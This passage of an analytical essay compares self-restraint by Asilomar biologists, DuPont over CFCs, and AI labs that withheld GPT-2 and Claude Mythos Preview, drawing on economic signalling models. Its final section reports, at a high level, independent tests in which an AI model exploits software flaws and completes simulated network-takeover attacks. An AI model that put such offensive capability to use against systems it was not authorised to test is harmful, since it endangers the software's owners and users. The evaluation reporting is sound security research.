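The scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but according to *Time* the newspapers responded with scare headlines. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, turned the argument into one about public health in a crowded city. In the summer of 1976 the city council called a three-month moratorium, which *Time* says applied to P3 work, and appointed a review board of residents that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor.

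After the board reported in January 1977, the council let the research resume under the NIH guidelines with some additions. It banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. David Baltimore of MIT, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, complained to his provost that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Until their new laboratory was ready, Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or leave town.

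In February 1977 members of Congress introduced the first of 12 bills to regulate the research. Scientists disliked Senator Edward Kennedy's bill most. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, it would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that six of the 11 commissioners would come from outside biology. A milder House bill would have extended the NIH's safety rules to private laboratories for two years.

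Some of the scientists who first raised the alarm now lobbied against the strictest proposals. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, explained that new findings had convinced them that the research could be safe. The most important findings concerned K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Experts on infection had concluded by 1977 that it was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. The scientists therefore had an honest reason to change their minds, though the change also suited their interests at the time.

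Many researchers supported some legislation and had asked Congress in the spring of 1977 for uniform national rules. Harvard lobbied for preemption, which would have stopped cities such as Cambridge from setting rules stricter than the federal ones. The Harvard Crimson reported that the university withdrew its support for one House bill after an amendment weakened the language on federal standards.

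Congress passed none of the bills. Revised NIH guidelines, which took effect on 2 January 1979, exempted many experiments and reduced the precautions required for others.

### Was the halt a costly signal?

When Berg paused his SV40 experiment in 1971, nobody was threatening to regulate him, and few people outside his field knew about the experiment. If he had thought SV40 harmless, he would have had little reason to fall behind his competitors, except perhaps to keep the good opinion of colleagues such as Pollack.

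The general halt of 1974 is harder to interpret, because even scientists who weren't worried had good reasons to comply. A scientist who stopped alone might lose a discovery to a rival, but if rivals stopped too, nobody gained much of an advantage. Scientists could also still do many valuable experiments, including most work with animal genes. And because eminent colleagues had publicly asked for the halt, ignoring it would probably have damaged a biologist's reputation. Everyone's compliance is therefore little evidence of how many were afraid.

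The decision to ask for a halt is better evidence. Cohen worked on plasmids that carry antibiotic resistance, so he was asking for restrictions on his own speciality. But the signers may have had a second motive. *Trust in Science*, an article on the ethics of gene editing, quotes Berg's later explanation that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". A scientist who cared only about avoiding those restrictions might have signed the same letter, but Berg's shock at the requests for plasmids suggests that he was also worried about disease.

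The halt did little to hurt the signers' commercial prospects. In November 1974, while the halt was still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's cloning method. Some Stanford scientists worried about how this would look while the university was advising others to go slowly, and Berg feared that publicity would distract people from the safety question. Cohen said he would make no personal gain from the patent. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. None of this proves that Cohen's or Boyer's concern was insincere, since the patent application didn't require any of the experiments they had deferred.

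The NIH guidelines became harder to obey in early 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. A UCSF researcher, apparently by mistake, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. The guidelines dealt with natural DNA that might carry unknown viruses, so Genentech legally avoided them by building an artificial insulin gene.

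The scientists' fears in 1974 were probably largely sincere, but they seem to have been mostly mistaken. Fredrickson noted in 1991 that none of the hazards discussed at Asilomar had appeared, but he thought it unfair to judge the participants by what they could not have known.

### Just enough restraint to avoid a law

Berg's remark about crippling restrictions fits an economic theory of why firms regulate themselves. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that because campaigning for a law takes time and money, firms can avoid one by voluntarily giving their opponents enough of what they want that the rest is not worth campaigning for.

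Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to campaigners, who are sure to win it if they spend 3. If the industry does nothing, they gain 7 by campaigning. If it adopts voluntary rules worth slightly more than 7 to them, a law would add less than 3, so they do not campaign. They end up about as well off as if they had campaigned and won, while the firms avoid the remaining burden of the law. But if a campaign would cost 8, the industry need only offer rules worth slightly more than 2. The public may thus get little protection from a serious danger because people find it hard to organise.

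Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. The theory could apply to many voluntary arrangements, perhaps including the 2026 White House accord on AI.

The theory explains some of what the biologists did. At Asilomar the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that strict recommendations might become legislation, and the lawyers' talk of outside control helped to produce an agreement. Federal law never replaced the guidelines. But the theory also predicts that enough restraint will keep opponents from organising, and they did organise. Cambridge held hearings, members of Congress introduced bills, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued in May 1977 to stop all recombinant DNA research.

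One reason may be that the biologists' restraint also warned people of the danger, whereas a chemical company can reduce its emissions quietly. In the example, the campaigners already know how much a law is worth to them. If news of the halt instead persuades them that the danger is twice as great, a law is worth 20. If the voluntary rules still provide about 70% of the protection, the law would now add about 6, which is twice the cost of the campaign.

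The guidelines also left out private companies, so campaigners still had something substantial to gain. Campaigning was easier in Cambridge than in Washington, because the council already had broad powers over public health and the mayor enjoyed confronting Harvard. When Congress took up the issue, the scientists argued that the danger was smaller than they had thought, rather than offering more restraint as the theory would predict. The theory therefore provides a plausible motive for the halt, but new evidence and lobbying seem to better explain why the bills failed.

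### Who should have decided

Critics object less to the halt than to how the organisers chose the question and who would answer it. Drawing on the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board, Yi recounts that Baltimore opened Asilomar by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, but did not invite him. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

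According to the historian Susan Wright, when the NIH asked for public comment on its guidelines, some critics wanted more research on the hazards before the experiments spread, some wanted rules for private laboratories, and others wanted more public representatives. The agency still published rules much like those the scientific experts had recommended. Wright calls Congress's later handling of private research a "non-decision".

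The organisers had a reasonable case for a narrow agenda. They had three and a half days to decide which experiments could restart, and a debate about eugenics would not have helped them judge whether K-12 could survive in the gut. But they left out people who could have helped with that question, and a wider group might have produced looser rules sooner. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists should have consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely an epidemic was. At Asilomar, Anderson asked the members of one working group which of them had experience with germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little.

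Fredrickson defends the scientists. He argues that they faced a risk nobody could measure, so they stopped and then went on cautiously. He thinks researchers should do the same in similar circumstances. The NIH held a public hearing in February 1976 although no law required one. The revised guidelines provided for regular changes and even for their own abolition, and the government added more members of the public to the committee that oversaw them. These are strengths, but most of them came late. By Fredrickson's account, the original guidelines had no proper procedure for revision and hardly changed for two and a half years.

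Events in Cambridge also weaken the argument that public involvement would have crippled the science. The residents on the review board allowed the research under rules that Time called only slightly stricter than the NIH's. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge to neighbouring cities because the dispute there was over and the rules were known. By 2024, according to Scheffler, 90 communities in the Boston area had regulations on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

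The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived the dispute. Hurlbut (2025) argued in *Taking responsibility* that such self-regulation may win scientists some autonomy in the short run but eventually breeds "reactive distrust". The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy wrote in an editorial that wider participation would probably have increased public trust in both the West and former colonies, according to a summary in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*.

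The organisers of an anniversary meeting at Asilomar accepted some of this criticism. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) reports 300 participants from 25 countries and many disciplines. The scientist Michael Imperiale told a reporter for Connecticut Public (2025) that so few people did this work in 1975 that they could more or less keep it under control. The tools have since become cheap and widely available, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting working again. He also now thinks researchers should not make these decisions alone.

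## DuPont and the ban on CFCs

In June 1974, a month before the biologists' letter appeared, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory that CFCs, a family of common industrial gases, could destroy part of the ozone layer. Like the biologists, they were describing a danger that nobody had yet measured. But Molina and Rowland did not make the gases, and the companies that did kept selling them.

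Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic and very stable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. Molina and Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer. Nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer.

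The American chemical company DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, was the largest producer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 a DuPont vice-president told Congress that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", according to the magazine Multinational Monitor (1990). In 1988 the company called for an end to CFCs, by which time it expected to profit from their replacements.

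### A promise without a date

While it opposed regulation, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the version from a New York Times advertisement of 30 June 1975, with the phrase "reputable evidence". DuPont did not say what evidence would be good enough, who would judge it or how soon production would stop.

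Along with the promise, DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results of research, to which it and other chemical companies contributed $3–5 million. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. The pledge therefore required nothing of DuPont in 1975 and helped it argue for delay. It would become a real commitment only if somebody later held the company to it. The Clinton White House later recounted that the National Academy of Sciences upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions in 1976, but nobody managed to hold DuPont to its pledge that year.

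Consumers began turning away from CFC aerosols before the research was settled. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The federal government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. European governments rejected the American approach, so producers such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and other US makers lost 20% of the global market because of the American action. American factories could now make more CFCs than their customers wanted, and the inflation-adjusted price stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont therefore had reason to want any further controls to apply to its foreign rivals too.

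### Shelving the substitutes

By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs but considered them all too toxic or too expensive. The journalist Eugene Linden writes in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (1993) that the company spent $15 million on this research and all but halted it shortly after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, because it no longer expected further regulation. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* puts the spending at about $70 million, but a DuPont spokeswoman gave the figure as $15 million in 1987.

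Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in the late 1980s, said that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". This was probably true, so companies had no reason to develop substitutes while CFCs were legal and cheap. Without substitutes, officials were reluctant to restrict CFCs.

DuPont also worked to keep CFCs legal. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend controls beyond aerosols, the company helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The alliance brought in businesses that used CFCs as well as those that made them. Linden reports that a senator remembered "a parade of CFC users" coming to tell him what a ban would do to them.

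The industry had some scientific support for waiting. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences reported that eventual ozone loss might be 2–4%, far below earlier estimates. But forecasts of ozone loss depended on how much CFC the world would make, and DuPont representatives repeatedly said at meetings that the market was "mature". When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in 1984 that it was growing, a DuPont manager accused him of being irresponsible. Output was in fact rising by about 7% a year. DuPont officials say they did not expect growth until 1986, and point to flat sales between 1980 and 1983. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the industry, later accused it of lying.

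Whichever account is right, DuPont erred by understating a danger. This benefited the company as long as CFCs were the product it had to sell. Watson presumably trusted DuPont's forecasts because it knew the business better than he did.

### The change of 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. The models had predicted a slow decline, not a sudden large loss, and researchers did not yet know whether CFCs or some natural process caused the hole. The public was alarmed anyway. By 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and EPA officials said that only an 85% reduction in production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere.

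That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review of the evidence. They found that if production kept growing, ozone would fall significantly in almost every scenario they tested. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed also believed that the US government would impose strict rules unless the industry acted first.

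DuPont waited until the alliance had announced its change of policy in September 1986 before announcing its own. In a statement dated 26 September, DuPont said it would be "prudent to limit" worldwide CFC emissions and supported an international agreement to do so, though it still saw no immediate hazard at current levels. It added that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough incentive to develop substitutes. With the right incentives, it said, companies could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years.

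DuPont gave up little by issuing this cautious warning. It did not cut its own production, and the limit it asked for would also apply to its competitors.

### What a limit was worth to DuPont

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont saw a limit on CFCs as the first step towards replacing them altogether. The two most widely used types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had brought in little profit since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to offer large customers substantial discounts. The substitutes needed sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so few companies could make them. The industry expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs.

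Customers could afford such a price because the chemical made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner. But they would not pay it voluntarily while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

On the day of the Montreal agreement in 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman gave a lower estimate, of two to five times the price of CFCs. Even that would have been attractive. A company that sold half as many tonnes at three times the price would have 50% more revenue, though its costs would also be higher.

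The original CFC patents ran out in the 1940s, so their expiry cannot explain DuPont's 1986 decision to turn against CFCs. Some observers have suggested that expiring patents drove the decision, but company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no such influence. However, patents on the substitutes gave DuPont substantial market power once the rules were in force, according to Denicolò (2008) in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, which draws on earlier work by two other economists.

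Profit alone cannot explain why DuPont came to support controls. Margins had been thin since the late 1970s and DuPont had published a list of possible substitutes in 1980, yet it opposed controls for the next six years. By 1986 the ozone hole had appeared, CFC sales were clearly growing and strict American rules looked likely. The political scientist Peter Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), gives most of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who influenced both the United States government and DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty needed all three of political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives. DuPont's behaviour fits their view best, because the economic incentive had little effect until the other two were present.

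### The Montreal Protocol

Delegates from 46 countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that industrial countries would first freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by mid-1999. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. The United States had asked for a 95% cut.

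DuPont supported the treaty, but its spokeswoman said that day that the treaty did not need to impose cuts because there was "no imminent hazard". The company wanted 20 to 30 years for the switch to substitutes, whereas the EPA wanted ten. DuPont preferred a weakened treaty to a stricter American law, and its support also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not favour European producers. The Europeans feared that DuPont had changed sides because it had made a breakthrough in substitutes.

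### The pledge comes due, 1988

On 22 February 1988 three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, challenged DuPont to keep its 1970s promise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, Heckert replied on 4 March. He repeated the promise but wrote that the scientific evidence did not yet "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

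On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, by 1.7–3% over the year and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the senators' letter had dated the company's earlier pledge to 1974. Heckert called it a 1975 commitment.

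DuPont was giving up a product with sales of $600 million a year. Its officials said the panel's findings, not the senators' letter, had changed their minds. They visited several senators that day to explain the new policy, but not Stafford, who had instigated the letter. One executive later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

The findings were new and worse than scientists had expected, so DuPont had an honest reason to reverse itself. But McFarland had sat on the panel as its only member from industry. This makes the company's surprise harder to believe, though it does not prove that Heckert knew the panel's conclusions when he refused the senators. DuPont also knew that the report would lead to stricter rules. Its vice-president for external affairs urged colleagues to move before other producers did, so that DuPont would get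 most of the public credit. A manager at ICI saw no great change in DuPont's position, since it had been clear for some time that CFCs would disappear.

Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, may have felt both motives. *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) reports that his children were delighted by the news, and that he told a reporter he was doing something important and "it felt good". Greenpeace's case study quotes him as saying that when governments are about to regulate 70% of a $3 billion market out of existence, "there is a tremendous market potential".

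DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs still had no date. The company later set a target of 2000, then brought it forward to 1996, and in March 1993 said it would stop at the end of 1994. Roberts (1994) reported that it would instead continue through 1995, at the Clinton administration's request. The 1988 letter embarrassed a company that was proud of its environmental reputation, so breaking the pledge would have hurt it somewhat. But for 13 years DuPont had been free to decide that the evidence was not good enough, and it changed its mind only when keeping the promise had become much cheaper.

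### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named alliances like the one between DuPont and the environmental groups "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states and towns forbade shops to sell alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, which politicians could repeat in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to want the laws to last, because their legal competitors could not sell on Sundays. Maxwell and Briscoe call the CFC version a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

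The same year, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory of raising rivals' costs, in which a firm can profit from a rule that hurts its competitors more than it hurts the firm itself. For example, a rule might add £2 to one firm's cost per unit and £5 to its rival's. If the market price then rises by £3, the first firm earns £1 more on each unit and the rival earns £2 less. The first firm gains from the rule as long as it does not lose too many sales because of the higher price. Critics suspect AI companies of seeking rules of this kind.

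The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* presents DuPont as an example of the strategy, but the ban hurt only some of DuPont's rivals. ICI and the other large producers could also make the new chemicals and, in Maxwell and Briscoe's judgement, shared in the gains. Small producers, especially those in developing countries, lost out because they could not compete in the new market, and customers paid the higher prices.

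Economists disagree about whether to welcome these coalitions. A 1996 Cato Institute article objects that presenting special-interest policies as environmental makes them easier to enact whether or not they protect the environment. *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) finds that environmental regulations work best when they bring tangible benefits to the firms they regulate, because those firms then lobby for the rules instead of against them. Both can be right, because industry support makes good and bad rules alike easier to pass and keep.

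### Denicolò's model: obeying a rule that does not exist yet

A firm that wants a stricter rule still has to persuade the government to pass one. Denicolò shows how a firm might bring about such a rule by doing more than the law already requires. In the theory of self-regulation that might explain the biologists' halt, firms do this to avoid a new law.

In his model, two firms make the same product, and each can use a cheap, dirty method or a more expensive, clean one. One firm, called the leader here, is better at the clean method. Both firms know whether cleaning up would be cheap or expensive. The government wants to do what is best for society but does not know the cost, and it thinks a rule requiring the clean method would probably be too expensive. The leader cannot change the government's mind by saying that compliance is cheap, because the leader would gain from the rule whether or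 not that were true.

But the leader can adopt the clean method before any rule exists. It loses money while its rival keeps using the dirty one, but it loses less if the clean method really is cheap. The figures in this table are invented.

| | If compliance is cheap | If compliance is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's yearly profit, both firms dirty | 10 | 10 |
| Leader's yearly profit, only the leader clean | 7 | 2 |
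| Leader's yearly profit, a rule makes both clean | 15 | 12 |
| Effect of the rule on society each year | +10 | −10 |

If the government thinks there is a 25% chance that compliance is cheap, it will not pass a rule, because the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only if that chance is above 50%.

If the leader goes clean for a year and the resulting rule lasts one year, a leader that can comply cheaply gives up 3 and then gains 5. A leader with high compliance costs would give up 8 to gain 2, so it stays dirty. So when the leader goes clean, the government can infer that compliance is cheap and the rule benefits society.

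A rule that lasts five years spoils the signal. The leader with expensive compliance would now gain 10 for giving up 8, so it has a reason to imitate the other. If every leader went clean, the government would learn nothing and would go back to its 25% estimate. In the equilibrium that Denicolò considers more reasonable, the leader sometimes imitates and the government sometimes passes the rule. (In another, no leader goes clean early and the government never acts.)

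With these numbers, leaders in 100 such industries would go clean in all 25 where compliance is cheap and in 25 of the 75 where it is expensive. The government would then see even odds that a clean leader's industry can comply cheaply, and would pass a rule in 80% of the cases where the leader is clean. That is just enough for an imitator to break even, since 80% of 10 is 8. Of the 40 resulting rules, 20 would help society and 20 would harm it.

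A stricter rule harms society whenever complying costs society more than the pollution would have. A leader's example can bring about such a rule only if the rule will last long enough for an imitator to recover its costs, which takes more than four years in this example. Most firms that lobby for a law presumably expect it to last longer than that, although the threshold depends on how much they lose by moving early.

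Denicolò gives the oil company Arco as a real example. In the 1980s Arco developed a cleaner petrol and asked California to base its new standards on it. The refiners' trade association opposed the rules. After California adopted them, a few large firms held more of the market, which suggests that Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense.

Denicolò also cites DuPont, but it fits his model less well. When the company estimated in September 1986 that substitutes would take five years, it had not replaced its main CFCs, so the estimate was only talk. Officials still found it useful, because the industry's concession that substitutes were possible gave the EPA and environmental groups a much stronger case for a phase-out. DuPont's announcement of March 1988 was closer to the signal in Denicolò's model. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called it "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could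 be available soon. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that he called for a complete phase-out himself that September. DuPont was still selling CFCs, but it was also spending money that it could recover only if customers switched to substitutes. According to Falkner, it committed more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

The signal proved accurate. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the high price of substitutes was not a serious obstacle, and demand for CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected.

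### A true warning from an interested company

In Denicolò's model, the government already knows how much damage the pollution does and is uncertain only about the cost of stopping it. Officials could likewise learn from DuPont's investments that substitutes were feasible, but not that CFCs destroyed ozone.

DuPont stressed scientific uncertainty while it wanted to sell CFCs. Once it had committed itself to substitutes, it stressed the risks of delay, and in 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. The science had also changed in the meantime, so an outsider who heard only the company could not have told whether new evidence or commercial interest had changed DuPont's position.

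Officials had evidence that did not come from DuPont. Shortly after the Montreal signing, scientists using research aircraft found chlorine monoxide in the Antarctic ozone hole, which tied the loss to chlorine, and the March 1988 panel confirmed the link. DuPont's eventual warning was true, even though the company profited from it, and the rule it supported was good. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere has since fallen, and the Antarctic hole has stopped growing. Rejecting controls because DuPont stood to gain would have been a serious mistake. The company's earlier reassurances were just as self-interested and did more damage. By Linden's count, the world produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988.

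DuPont's motives mattered more when Congress wrote the details. The company planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, related chemicals that also damage ozone, but less than CFCs do. It told Congress that even the possibility of limits on HCFCs would discourage investment. Congress limited them anyway in 1990 and set an eventual ban on the most widely used one. It also taxed the windfall profits that producers could make from CFCs as supplies ran short.

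## AI models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

An AI company that calls a model too dangerous to release may make people want it more, because the company is also claiming that the model is unusually capable. A model that finds security flaws well enough to alarm its maker would also be useful to a bank that wants to repair its own software. In contrast, DuPont's 1988 announcement that it would give up CFCs because they damaged the ozone layer gave nobody a new reason to buy them.

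A company could therefore publish the same announcement out of fear or to boast. Outsiders can check the claim about capability by giving the model tasks. The claim about harm is harder to check, because it also depends on who would misuse the model and how well their targets would defend themselves.

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, which then had no commercial product, announced the language model GPT-2. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. The company withheld the full model, the training code and the data, and released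 a version less than a tenth of the size.

The same post could also have served as an advertisement. It listed record scores on several standard tests, described the model's writing as having "unprecedented quality" and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But OpenAI also admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss what such models might do.

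OpenAI then released larger versions in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Who could use the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI only |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | Selected partners, including four research organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Everyone |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

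Others soon built similar models despite the delay. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. None of them had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size, but other developers had released larger ones by the time OpenAI completed its own release, which Synced (2019) reported on 5 November.

OpenAI's partners used the nine months to study possible misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could misuse GPT-2 by training it further on their own texts, and produced propaganda for four ideologies, including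 white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the public had not yet had access to the full model. But a version that readers found almost as convincing had been available since August. If GPT-2 had been very useful to propagandists, somebody would probably have noticed by November, although OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

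OpenAI now thinks it worried too much about GPT-2. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the release as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. The company says it has since adopted iterative deployment, releasing a series of steadily more capable models and learning from how people use them. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting its safety history. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called the fear "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

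Some of the people involved meant the release partly as practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work and would have to create them. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had released a similar model in stages. He applauded OpenAI's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

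The delay was weak evidence that OpenAI believed its own warning. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost no customers by waiting, and the announcement brought it a great deal of attention. People who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm also have a reason to discount later warnings, especially from the people who issued that one. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei both put their names to the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic.

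### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In March 2026 a data leak revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model more powerful than any it was selling. The company announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

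Anthropic described three of Mythos's discoveries in detail. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The software's maintainers had already fixed all three problems. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a code that reveals nothing about a flaw but lets the company prove later that it knew the details in April.

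Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These organisations were to use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

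This was a sensible way to protect widely used software. It would also have been a good way to introduce an expensive product to some of the world's largest technology buyers. Anthropic also used the announcement to tell officials that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. An American developer could expect to benefit from that policy.

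### What independent testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

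The institute also simulated a 32-step attack to take over a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and finishing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May and was the first model to solve a second network.

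These tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but they don't show how much damage it could do. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly protected networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

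On 13 May, Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the same institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that OpenAI had already made GPT-5.5 generally available. Anthropic had predicted in April that such capabilities would soon spread. Both models could be dangerous, but by May, five weeks after the announcement, withholding Mythos could do much less to keep such tools from attackers.

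Other people questioned whether finding the flaws Anthropic had showcased required such a powerful model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reports that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis when given the relevant code. According to The Decoder, all eight models in the test spotted one of the showcased flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort had a commercial reason to make Mythos look less special, because he founded AISLE, a company with a rival system for finding bugs. His models also had an easier task because he had shown them where to look, whereas Mythos had to find the flaws in large bodies of code.

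The results also depended on the software. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported that Mythos had found just one vulnerability in it. He concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser. Other AI tools had already searched curl, which may help explain the difference; AISLE alone had reported five flaws in it. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is the company's own count, but together with the British tests and Mozilla's fixes, it makes it unlikely that Anthropic simply invented the danger to attract attention.

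### How officials and investors reacted

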